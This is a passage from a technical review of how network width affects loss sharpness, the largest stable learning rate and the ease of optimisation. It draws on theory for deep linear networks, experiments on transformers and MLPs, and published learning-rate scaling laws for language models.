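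Singh and colleagues generalise the result to deep linear networks with balanced layers and inputs that vary equally in every direction. Their formula for the sharpness at the least-squares solution includes the depth and the sizes of the inputs and labels, but not the hidden width.

Training doesn't always reach a balanced solution. Very small steps preserve the difference ‖a‖² − ‖b‖², which starts at about n − 1 under SP, so training ends at a sharpness of at least n − 1 even though much flatter solutions exist. Each larger step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²r², which gradually balances the layers while the error r is large. The sharpness of a wide SP network therefore depends on the starting weights and the learning rate, and width doesn't force it to be high.

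A related result concerns networks with several parallel pathways, each a separate stack of layers, whose outputs are added together. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied how such networks divide the work between pathways. If pathway h carries a share σₕ of a target signal σ, the sharpness for that signal at a perfect fit is

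L(σ₁^(2−2/L) + … + σ_H^(2−2/L)),

where L is the depth and H is the number of pathways. For L above 2, the exponent is greater than 1, so splitting the signal equally gives the lowest sharpness. It is lower than for a single pathway by a factor of H^(2/L−1). With four layers and σ = 1, one pathway has a sharpness of 4, and four equal pathways have a sharpness of 2.

With a very small learning rate, the pathway that starts slightly ahead eventually carries the whole signal, which gives a sharp solution. If the learning rate η is too high for that solution to be stable, the resulting oscillations move some of the signal to the other pathways until sharpness falls to about 2/η. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small tanh network with two pathways.

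Adding parallel pathways makes a network larger, and here it lowers the minimum sharpness. But the number of pathways generally differs from the hidden width, because ordinary layers mix all their units together. The two are equal in the two-layer example, where each hidden unit is its own pathway. With L = 2 the factor is exactly 1, which agrees with the minimum of 2|y| at every width.

### Curvature in a language model with 7 billion parameters

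Most measurements of sharpness come from models with around 10 million parameters. Finding the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian can take hundreds of iterations, and each one needs second derivatives that the fast attention code used in large models often doesn't support. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead uses critical sharpness, which takes less compute to measure. It is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would increase the loss.

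To find η_c, they try the update the optimiser has already computed at different sizes. They double or halve the learning rate until the loss switches between falling and rising, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the switch. For example, if the loss falls at a rate of 0.02 but rises at 0.04, η_c lies between them, and they test 0.03 next. Each test only requires computing the loss, and five or six are usually enough.

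Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update rather than along the direction of greatest curvature, as ordinary sharpness does. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the square of the gradient's component along each eigenvector. It therefore equals ordinary sharpness only if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, and is otherwise lower. In the earlier example with curvatures of 20 and 1, a gradient with equal components in both directions gives a critical sharpness of 10.5, compared with an ordinary sharpness of 20. The next step would then reduce the loss at any learning rate below about 0.19, although repeated steps at a rate above 0.1 would diverge.

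For the rescaled sharpness that matters with Adam, Kalra and colleagues derive a limit of

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the weight decay and β₁ controls how long Adam's running average of the gradient lasts. With β₁ = 0.9 and negligible weight decay, this is 38/η. In a transformer with about 100 million parameters, the rescaled sharpness followed this limit. It fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while the rate was constant and rose as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at somewhat lower values.

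They then measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material. Critical sharpness dropped quickly early in training and then rose through the rest of both stages. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening in language models of this size.

Kalra and colleagues took the measurements with batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the stability limit. They also didn't have the optimiser's original state, so they rebuilt Adam's running averages by processing 100 batches without changing the weights. These approximations affect the exact values more than the upward trend.

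The trend is weak evidence about the effect of width, because OLMo-2's learning rate fell almost throughout training, which raised the stability limit and left room for sharpness to increase. The 100-million-parameter model also differs from OLMo-2 7B in depth, data and training length, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of width either. Isolating it would require models of several widths with the same depth, data and learning-rate schedule. Measuring critical sharpness takes little enough compute to make such a test practical at this scale.

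## Whether wider networks need smaller learning rates

The curvature results suggest that the largest stable learning rate for a network in the standard parametrisation (SP) is proportional to 1/width. When researchers tested this by training networks of many widths, the learning rates that worked usually fell as width grew, though in many cases more slowly than 1/width. A smaller learning rate does not necessarily make training slower.

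### The largest rate at which training can start

Iyer and colleagues define the maximal initial learning rate as the largest constant rate at which a freshly initialised network reaches a threshold accuracy within ten epochs. The threshold is the accuracy of a linear classifier, 92.5% on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10. To find the rate, they train the network at the midpoint of an interval of rates, keep the upper half if it reaches the threshold and the lower half if it doesn't, and repeat from the same initial weights. Five rounds shrink the interval to 1/32 of its original length.

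They applied this search to fully connected ReLU networks with 5 to 30 layers, using SGD and 25 random initialisations per shape. The input layer trained at a hundredth of the rate of the other layers, because the right rate for it depends on the size of the input more than on the width. The results followed a power law:

maximal initial learning rate ∝ (depth × width)^(−a).

For networks at least eight times as wide as they were deep, the exponent a was between 0.69 and 0.76 on both datasets. At a = 0.7, a network sixteen times wider needs a learning rate about seven times smaller. The theory of Karakida and colleagues, with an exponent of 1, implies a rate sixteen times smaller. Doubling the number of layers lowers the learning rate as much as doubling the width does.

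In every network Iyer and colleagues compared, the maximal initial learning rate was above 2 divided by the initial sharpness, which fits the early drop in sharpness described above. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns convergence to the lowest possible loss, whereas a run at the maximal initial rate only has to match a linear classifier. Some of these runs became unstable later. The exponent depends on the task, since it was smaller on random Gaussian data, and Iyer and colleagues have no explanation for its value. Their networks had no normalisation layers, so the law may not hold for transformers.

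### Why theory predicted a steeper fall

Haas and colleagues offer a reason why wide SP networks tolerate such high rates. They consider SGD with one learning rate for all layers, proportional to n^(−α), where n is the width. Earlier theory classed every α below 1 as unstable because of the output layer, which produces the logits (the network's raw scores for each possible answer).

Let x be the vector that enters the output layer. One step of SGD changes the output weights by the learning rate times the error times x. If the network then sees the same input again, its logits have changed by

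learning rate × error × ‖x‖².

The vector x has n entries of typical size 1, so ‖x‖² is about n and the logits change by an amount of order n^(1−α). With α = ½, that is 32 at n = 1,024 and 128 at n = 16,384, ignoring constants. Only an α of at least 1 stops the change from growing with width. But at α = 1, as under NTP, the hidden features of a very wide network hardly change. In practice, the best learning rates often fall only about as fast as 1/√n, and wide SP networks still learn useful features.

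### Why growing logits need not destabilise training

The loss function explains this. Classifiers and language models use a softmax to turn their logits into probabilities p, and are trained with the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Each entry lies between −1 and 1, however large the logits become. With a squared loss, the gradient is f − y, where f is the vector of logits, so it grows as the logits grow.

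Suppose a network gives two classes logits of 50 and 0, and the second class is correct. The cross-entropy gradient is almost exactly (1, −1), and it stays the same if the first logit rises to 5,000. Under a squared loss, the gradient is (50, −1) and then (5,000, −1). The larger gradient causes a larger step, which makes the logits larger still, and training diverges. Cross-entropy breaks this loop at the output, so the updates stay bounded even when the loss is very high, as it is here at about 50 and 5,000.

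For networks with at least two hidden layers, Haas and colleagues prove that cross-entropy gives three regimes:

| Learning rate n^(−α) | Regime | Logits | Hidden activations and gradients | Change in hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 1 | stable | bounded | bounded | order 1/√n or less |
| ½ ≤ α < 1 | controlled divergence | grow as n^(1−α) | bounded | order n^(½−α) |
| α < ½ | catastrophic | grow without limit | grow without limit | grows without limit |

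At α = ½, the hidden features change by the same amount at every width. At larger learning rates, the updates to the hidden layers are too large and magnify the activations, which in turn magnify the gradients passed back through the network. The softmax can't prevent this because it only bounds the error at the output. Under a squared loss there is no middle regime, and training goes straight from stable to catastrophically unstable as soon as α drops below 1.

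With SGD, cross-entropy therefore removes the output layer's limit of 1/n, so the maximum learning rate is the hidden layers' limit of 1/√n. The input layer can use a rate that stays constant as width grows. A network with only one hidden layer has no matrix between hidden layers, so its controlled-divergence regime extends up to a constant learning rate. With Adam, the hidden layers' limit is 1/n, as under μP.

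### Tests on image classifiers and language models

Haas and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons up to 16,384 units wide for a single pass through each dataset. They also trained GPT-style transformers with widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, the widest of which had 1.4 billion parameters. All the transformers had six blocks and the same batch size and number of training tokens, so the comparison isolates width better than most. The table gives the simplest power of n that roughly matches the best learning rates.

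| Network | Optimiser | Loss | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer perceptron | SGD | cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| 8-layer perceptron | SGD | squared | 1/n |
| Deep perceptron | Adam | either | 1/n |
| Transformer | SGD | cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| Transformer, trainable normalisation gains | Adam | cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| Transformer, fixed normalisation gains | Adam | cross-entropy | closer to 1/n |

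The transformer results with Adam depend on the gains, the learned factors by which normalisation layers scale each entry. Gains behave like input weights and learn best at a rate that does not change with width, so training them raises the best single learning rate for all the weights. The exponents are approximate because each transformer experiment with Adam covers only three widths with one random seed.

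The strongest support for the explanation comes from experiments that varied both the loss and the parametrisation. In 8-layer perceptrons trained with SGD under SP, cross-entropy did far better than the squared loss at large widths. Under μP, which keeps the logits bounded, the squared loss did slightly better than cross-entropy. The squared loss's poor results under SP therefore come from how SP scales with width, not from the loss alone.

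Shallow networks can hide the effect of width on the best learning rate. On MNIST, Haas and colleagues found that the best SGD rate hardly changed with width in perceptrons with two to four layers, and the 1/√n trend became clear only with six to ten. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best rate stayed the same over many widths and began to fall only at 16,384. Shallow networks can apparently recover from oversized updates that deeper ones can't.

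### Other explanations for the high rates

Alternatively, updates may become less aligned with a layer's inputs as width grows, which would make large steps less harmful. The spectral-norm measurements described earlier are evidence against this, because alignment barely depended on width. But Haas and colleagues took those measurements with about 131,000 tokens per batch, far fewer than Kosson and colleagues used, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

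The catapult effect could also help, because it lets training recover after starting with a learning rate above the classical limit. Haas and colleagues tested this by simulating a two-layer linear network under SP with a squared loss, and the largest stable learning rate still fell as 1/n. Catapults are therefore not a sufficient explanation in that network, though they may still help nonlinear ones.

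The gap between theory and experiment was larger in two-layer networks trained for one pass than in deeper ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the third possible explanation were right, that small departures from infinite-width theory build up over many layers or steps.

### Learning rates published for language models

Developers have long given larger language models smaller learning rates. Haas and colleagues plotted the published rates for OpenAI's GPT-3 models (2020) against width n and found that they fell as n^(−0.648), or by about 36% for each doubling of width. In the Pythia models compared earlier, the rate fell 3.75-fold while width rose 3.3-fold, slightly steeper than 1/n. Neither figure measures the effect of width alone. The larger GPT-3 models also had more layers, more attention heads and bigger batches, and developers may not have chosen the best rates for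 either family.

More recent work fits formulas to the best learning rates from many small runs. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes with AdamW, widening and deepening them in the same proportion. The best rate fell as N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

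Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) fits a similar law to mixture-of-experts models trained with the Muon optimiser. At a batch size of 8 million tokens, the learning rate is proportional to N^(−0.46) × D^(−0.27), where N counts only the parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 3 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the law predicts a learning rate of about 0.00032. Laguna XS.2 used batches three times as large, so Poolside multiplied the prediction by √3 to get 0.00055, then chose 0.0005 to leave a safety margin.

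Training length affects the best learning rate even when the network stays the same. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model with 208 million parameters on between 10 billion and 166 billion tokens, and the best rate fell as D^(−0.32), where D is the number of tokens. According to the paper, Bjorck and colleagues had found the same exponent for AdamW. Training on 16 times as many tokens therefore divides the best rate by about 2.4.

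| Source | What changed between models | Best or published learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fitted by Haas and colleagues | width, depth, heads, batch size | n^(−0.65) |
| Zhou and colleagues | width and depth together, tokens | N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35) |
| Poolside | active parameters, tokens | N^(−0.46) D^(−0.27) |
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* | tokens only | D^(−0.32) |

A rough conversion shows how easily the effects of width, depth and training length get mixed up. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows roughly as n³, so Zhou and colleagues' N^(−0.22) becomes n^(−0.67). If the number of training tokens also grows in proportion to N, the best learning rate falls as n^(−1.72). A plot of these rates against width would show a fall much steeper than 1/n, but about three-fifths of it (on a logarithmic scale) would come from longer training. Poolside's exponent is equivalent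 to n^(−0.93) if only width grows and n^(−1.39) if depth grows too.

The learning rate also doesn't fall at the same pace at every model size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a formula that levels off for small models. *Dobb* (2026), a paper on an optimiser, fits a power law to smaller models, then uses the same learning rate, 0.0025, at both 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters.

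The cleanest evidence on width comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*. They trained 12-layer models with widths from 256 to 2,048, using the same batch size and comparing them at the same number of tokens. Power laws fitted to the smaller models predicted learning rates that were too low for the largest one, so no single exponent described the whole range of widths, even with everything else held constant.

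These laws usually assume one learning rate for the whole network, and Zhou and colleagues found that this worked well. In models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, their fitted rate led to better scores on two knowledge tests than rates transferred from a small model with an extended version of μP. The μP recipe also changed the initial weights and weight decay, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rates. Zhou and colleagues also found no significant gain from tuning separate rates for the embeddings, output layer, router and hidden layers.

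### Why a smaller rate can train just as fast

In a network whose output is the sum of n weights, all starting at zero, with a target output of 1, every weight needs to increase. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η per step, so the output rises by about ηn per step.

| Width n | Learning rate η | Change in output per step | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 |
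| 16,000 | 0.00000625 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 0.0001 | 1.6 | overshoots on the first |

The wider network needs a learning rate sixteen times smaller than the narrow network's, because it would overshoot at the larger rate. It still reaches the target in the same number of steps, since each weight moves less but more weights contribute to the change in output.

In a real network, the learning rate η is an even weaker guide to speed, because the weights change size during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measure the effective learning rate, which is essentially the size of an update relative to the weights. It is proportional to η before equilibrium but to √η at equilibrium, as shown earlier, so cutting η fourfold then only halves the effective learning rate.

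This also explains why the best learning rates in their experiments levelled off. Halving the effective rate requires a fourfold cut in η at equilibrium, but only a twofold cut before it. Small learning rates take a long time to reach equilibrium. With a weight decay of 0.1 and η = 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015, the timescale is 327,680 steps, longer than any of their runs. The best effective rate followed a power law more closely than the best learning rate did.

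Without weight decay, a larger learning rate makes the weights grow faster, which cancels its effect on the size of each step relative to the weights. In models with 64 million parameters, runs with different large learning rates converged to the same effective learning rate and ended with nearly the same loss.

### What would count as slower training

Width would slow training if a wider network, at its own best learning rate, needed more steps to reach the same loss. The comparison should use the same data, batch size and depth, and search for the best learning rate and schedule at each width. Otherwise, a rate that suits the narrow network could make the wide one look hard to train. Steps should also be counted separately from computation, because each step of a wider network takes more arithmetic. A wider network can therefore need more computation to train even if it learns faster per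 step.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues use a related measure, the extra computation a run would need to match the loss of a better-tuned one. In one test, they extrapolated the learning rate for their widest model from narrower ones. The predicted rate was too low and left the loss about 0.003 higher after 100 billion tokens. They estimate that making up the difference would take about 8% more computation. This slowdown is real, but choosing a better learning rate for that width removes it.

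Width can also slow learning in part of a network when one layer limits the learning rate for all the others. In SP with SGD and a squared loss, for example, the output layer forces the learning rate to shrink as 1/n, so the change in the hidden features shrinks as 1/√n. In Haas and colleagues' experiments, the loss in this setting did not steadily improve with width. The small learning rate does impair training here, because the hidden layers could safely use a higher one. μP avoids this problem by giving each layer its own learning rate and scaling down the initial output weights.

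## Evidence that width makes optimisation easier

Deep linear networks give the clearest evidence that width helps optimisation. They multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between, so the network is equivalent to a single matrix. Once the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, extra width doesn't let the network represent anything new, so if a wider network trains faster, the reason must be easier optimisation.

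### Narrow deep networks can take exponentially long

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies networks of width 1, in which each layer has a single weight. For an input of 1, the output is the product of all the weights, and its slope with respect to one weight is the product of the others. Under fan-in scaling, the weights start with variance 1. The mean square of the product is also 1, but only because a few random draws give enormous products. A typical product of 50 Gaussian weights is about 10⁻¹⁴ in magnitude, so the gradient is tiny too.

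Shamir proved that gradient descent then almost always needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with depth. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because the theorem covers every rate up to a limit that also grows exponentially with depth.

If the target is negative, starting every weight near 1 only delays the problem. The product has to pass through zero to get from 1 to −1, and all the weights shrink together on the way. Once 50 weights have each fallen to 0.7, their product is about 0.00000002, and progress almost stops until one weight turns negative.

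The slowdown can also occur at larger widths. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices to reproduce the negative of the identity matrix. With two of the three initialisations, including the standard one, the number of training steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth. This growth disappeared with the third, which started each matrix as the identity plus a larger amount of noise. The slowdown was uncommon with other targets, perhaps because one matrix can change continuously into another without passing through zero.

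### Why enough width restores fast convergence

*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) proves that enough width removes the exponential slowdown. For a squared loss and random Gaussian weights, gradient descent comes within ε of the lowest possible loss in a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε). The condition number of the data, κ, is high when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent on ordinary linear regression needs the same number of steps, so depth does not increase the number of steps when the network is wide enough.

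The proof tracks the network's predictions instead of its weights. Ignoring small terms, one step with learning rate η changes the errors from r to (I − ηP)r, where P is the tangent kernel. P is a sum of one term per layer, each combining the product of the weight matrices below that layer, applied to the data, with the product of those above it. If these products stretch all the relevant directions by similar amounts, the condition number of P is close to that of the data. A network with L layers has a kernel about L times larger, but the learning rate must be L times smaller, which cancels the increase.

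Long products of random matrices behave this way only if the matrices are wide. The table shows what happens to a vector of length 1 after it is multiplied by 50 Gaussian matrices of size n × n, with entries of standard deviation 1/√n.

| Width n | Typical final length | Typical variation between random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ | a factor of 2,600 |
| 16 | 0.20 | a factor of 3.6 |
| 256 | 0.91 | a factor of 1.4 |
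| 4,096 | 0.99 | a factor of 1.08 |

Each output of a wide matrix is a sum of many random products, so the length of the activation vector changes little from layer to layer. The condition number of each square matrix still grows with its width n, but the data occupy only a few directions in a wide layer, and these are unlikely to line up with the small share of directions that the matrix shrinks almost to zero.

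The width that the proof requires is at least a constant times

L · r · κ³ · d_out · (1 + ‖Φ‖²),

where r is the number of independent directions in the data, d_out is the number of outputs and Φ is the matrix that the network should learn. For 50 layers, 784 input directions, κ = 10 and ten outputs, the first four factors alone give nearly 400 million units per layer. For Shamir's eight-layer problem, the formula gives 10,000 times the constant, far above the width of 25 in the experiment. The two results are therefore compatible, but they leave a large gap between widths that provably fail and widths that provably work. Du and Hu say it is unknown whether the requirement is tight. They also note that adaptive optimisers and skip connections could help instead of width.

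### The depth-to-width ratio

In the table, the variance of the logarithm of the final length is about L/(2n) for wide layers, so it depends on depth relative to width. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that this logarithm is approximately Gaussian when the number and size of the matrices grow together, and applies the result to gradients in ReLU networks.

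*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) extends the analysis to a wide class of nonlinear networks. The depth-to-width ratio L/n acts as an effective depth, which controls how much individual units fluctuate and how strongly they are correlated. Hanin also proves that a simplified form of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem occurs if and only if L/n is large. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), these fluctuations can start to dominate once depth is comparable to width.

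The language models tabulated at the start have L/n between 0.008 and 0.018. In a linear network with a ratio of 0.018, the final length would vary by only about 10% between random draws. The comparison is rough, because a transformer layer contains several matrices and has residual connections. But it suggests that current models are already wide enough to avoid this problem, and that making them wider would do little more to prevent it.

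### Convergence in wide nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks need a different argument, because their loss is not convex even close to a perfect fit. Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, base theirs on a condition they call PL*, a variant of one named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz. A loss ℒ satisfies it in a region if, for some positive number μ,

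‖∇ℒ(w)‖² ≥ μℒ(w)

at every point w in that region. The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so training cannot get stuck at a bad solution. With very small steps, the loss falls at a rate of ‖∇ℒ‖², which is at least μℒ, so it shrinks exponentially.

For a squared loss, μ can be the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the gradient responds to the combination of errors that is hardest to correct. The proof for wide networks has three parts:

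- At initialisation, the smallest eigenvalue is above zero.
- Within a ball around the starting weights, it changes by at most an amount of order 1/√n, so in a wide enough network it stays above zero.
- If the ball is large enough, with a radius of order 1/μ, it contains a perfect fit, and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast.

The first part requires at least as many parameters as there are outputs to fit. Otherwise, the kernel always has a zero eigenvalue and PL* fails everywhere. Language models often don't meet this requirement because they train on far more tokens than they have parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the condition holds only while the loss is above some threshold.

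Because of the second part, the theorem has little bearing on networks that learn features. The kernel of a wide network stays nearly constant under NTP, but under μP it changes at every width, as in the earlier two-layer example. Training still converges in that example, and the larger kernel speeds it up, but the theorem doesn't explain why. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about networks in the standard parametrisation. Several proofs rely on the parameters of these networks staying near their starting values, but practical networks learn features, plausibly because their width is finite and their learning rates exceed what the theory allows.

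Such proofs can also require enormous widths. Du and Hu quote a 2018 result for ReLU networks that requires a width of order N³⁰L³⁰ for N training examples and L layers. With 1,000 examples and ten layers, N³⁰L³⁰ is 10¹²⁰.

### Width and the conditioning of the loss

PL* guarantees convergence, but the speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number κ, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. On a quadratic loss, the best constant learning rate multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, which is 0.5 for κ = 3 and 0.98 for κ = 100. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) studies this ratio for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which for a squared loss is the part of the Hessian that doesn't depend on the prediction errors. The paper ignores the matrix's zero eigenvalues, because gradient descent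 doesn't move in those directions.

For a linear network with first-layer weights V and output weights W, they prove that the condition number is at most that of the input covariance multiplied by

(σ²_max(W) + σ²_max(V)) / (σ²_min(W) + σ²_min(V)),

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values. With 784 inputs, ten outputs and He initialisation, the random-matrix formulas from earlier give a factor of about 7.0 at a width of 1,024 and 2.3 at 16,384. It approaches 1 as the network widens, because V becomes a very tall matrix, which stretches all its inputs almost equally.

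In deeper linear networks of fixed width, the condition number grew roughly as the square of the depth. Widening the layers in proportion to depth slowed this growth, and when the width increased enough with each added layer, the condition number fell as the network deepened. This is consistent with the depth-to-width ratio being important. Skip connections also lowered the condition number.

The trend reversed in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. On 500 handwritten digits, the condition number rose with width. The parametrisation may explain this because, as in SP, the output layer's contribution to the matrix grows with width while the first layer's stays constant, so the conditioning of a wide network depends mainly on the output layer. The measurement covers only the start of training in one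 small network, but it shows that conditioning results for linear networks don't necessarily hold for nonlinear ones.

### How width changes bad stationary points

Training can also get stuck at a stationary point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. Widening a network doesn't remove these points. *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) builds on the principle that a network's loss landscape contains all the stationary points of every narrower network. But width can change whether training can escape them.

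One way to carry a stationary point over to a wider network is to split a hidden unit in two. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) analyses this for smooth activation functions and a squared loss. Both copies keep the original incoming weights, while one gets λ times the original output weight and the other gets 1 − λ times it. If the output weight was 3, the copies could have 1 and 2, or 5 and −2. The network computes the same function for every λ, so a single stationary point becomes a line of them, or a higher-dimensional set if there are more copies.

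The next question is whether the loss can fall from a point on this line. Suppose the incoming weights of the two copies move apart by a small vector e, in such a way that their first-order effects on the output cancel. The loss then changes by about

½λ(1 − λ) · eᵀHe,

where H is a small matrix, the inner Hessian, that depends on the split unit and the training errors. If eᵀHe is positive for every e, splitting a local minimum gives local minima for λ between 0 and 1 and saddle points, which have a way down, for λ outside that range. If it is always negative, the two ranges swap. If its sign depends on e, every point on the line is a saddle. Splitting a saddle always gives saddles, as Ding and colleagues prove.

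Adding a unit with an output weight of zero also leaves the function unchanged. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Zhang, Zhang and Luo prove that if the narrow network is stuck at a nonzero loss, almost every choice of incoming weights for the new unit gives a nonzero gradient, so the network can start learning again immediately. In the remaining cases, where the gradient is still zero, the point is a saddle.

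These results support the view that width makes traps easier to escape, but they don't show how long escape takes. The loss can be nearly flat around a saddle, and splitting can leave some local minima in place. A wide network trained from random weights may also never come near these points.

### Loss curves at different widths

The theory suggests that width should help up to a point and then make little difference. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) found roughly this pattern in image classifiers and transformers trained under μP. When each example appeared only once, wide networks had nearly identical loss curves early in training and made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples. Later, the narrower networks fell behind one by one.

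The width needed to match the widest networks depended on the task. About 128 channels were enough for a full pass through CIFAR-5M, a set of 5 million small images. Networks trained on ImageNet needed about 512 channels over four passes, and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000. In language models, the curves of wider networks stayed close to each other for longer.

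To see whether random initialisation caused the gaps, they averaged the outputs of several narrow networks with different starting weights. Averaging cancels random differences between networks, which shrink in proportion to 1/width. The ensembles did better than their members but worse than a single wider network, so most of the narrow networks' disadvantage was systematic.

The pattern was weaker when networks were trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images. Their training losses differed greatly even at large widths, and Vyas and colleagues report that overfitting can break the trend of wider networks doing better. Width therefore helps most reliably when training data are plentiful.

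### How many steps a wider network needs

More recent experiments have tuned the learning rate at each width, though they mostly report the loss after a fixed amount of training, not the steps needed to reach a given loss. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) trained Llama-style transformers on Wikipedia text with Adam under μP. The part of the loss that more width can remove fell with width n as n^(−0.52), or by a factor of about 4.2 for a sixteenfold increase in width.

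The experiments by Kosson and colleagues described earlier also vary only width, at tuned learning rates. Each wider model ended with a lower loss after the same number of steps, so it must have reached the narrower model's final loss in fewer steps. The final losses aren't enough to work out how many fewer, especially because the loss often drops quickly when the learning rate falls at the end of a run.

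*The Depth Delusion* (2026) compares width with depth. With 16 layers, the loss fell from 3.929 at width 256 to 3.435 at 512, 3.128 at 1,024 and 3.049 at 1,536. With the width fixed at 512, the loss fell as depth increased to 16 layers, then rose slightly from 3.435 to 3.468 at 24 layers.

Larger batches can also reduce the number of steps, but wider models don't seem to benefit from them much more than narrow ones do. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) measured the critical batch size, beyond which doubling the batch no longer comes close to halving the number of steps. For a fixed amount of data, it grew only as the 0.087 power of the number of parameters, or by about 26% from the smallest model (85 million parameters) to the largest (1.2 billion). Increasing width had almost the same effect as increasing depth. *How to Allocate Your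 Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the relation between batch size and the number of steps hardly depends on model size.

*A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses when a wider network's faster progress makes up for the extra computation in each step. The model has a fixed random layer and a trained linear output. The optimiser gives every update the same length, so its effective learning rate rises as the gradient shrinks. A wider network can fit more of the target, which makes the gradient smaller and the effective rate higher.

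Whether the faster learning outweighs the extra computation depends on the data. If the variance of the data in its k-th direction falls as k⁻³, and the target depends mainly on the leading directions, the effective learning rate grows as the 1.5 power of width while the network is still too narrow to capture the whole target. Doubling the width doubles the computation per step but multiplies the effective rate by about 2.8. With a slower decay, such as k^(−1.8), the effective rate grows more slowly than the computation per step. Lavie and colleagues measured about that decay in residual networks on CIFAR-5M. In linearised versions of these networks, whose features cannot change, narrow models used less computation to reach a given loss until they ran out of capacity.

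### Easier optimisation or more capacity

A wider network can represent more functions, so a lower loss doesn't prove that it is easier to optimise. Even reaching a given loss in fewer steps isn't proof. A common formula for the loss of a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The last term, which measures how much remains to be learned from more data, doesn't depend on N. Suppose the target loss is 0.5 above L₀, and the size term is 0.4 for a narrow model and 0.2 for a wide one. The narrow model must then reduce its data term to 0.1, and the wide one only to 0.3. With β = 0.51, the narrow model needs 8.6 times as many tokens, entirely because its floor is higher. Lavie and colleagues likewise attribute part of the speed-up in their model to a lower floor.

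Comparing networks before they approach their lowest achievable loss is a fairer test. The early loss curves from Vyas and colleagues show almost no advantage from increasing width beyond a certain point, which suggests that extra capacity causes much of the later gap between wide and narrow networks. Comparing ensembles with single networks doesn't settle the question, because a wide network can combine all its units at every layer, while the members of an ensemble can't share features.

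Narrow networks can also fail on tasks they have the capacity to learn. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. The narrow networks did badly on the rare tasks, even though they could represent a solution to each one, and training ten times longer didn't help.

This happens because tasks compete for units. In their model, the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's variance. Suppose a common task makes up 88% of the data, a rare one makes up 12%, and the features of each have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first three features have utilities of 0.88, 0.22 and 0.098, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.12. The best network of width 2 therefore uses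 both units for the common task, and a network needs a width of at least 3 to learn anything about the rare one.

This competition affects training directly. When Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, narrow networks learned a little each time the task appeared, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks kept more of what they had learned. They had already learned the common tasks well, so the gradients for those tasks had become weak. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although these models differed in more than width.

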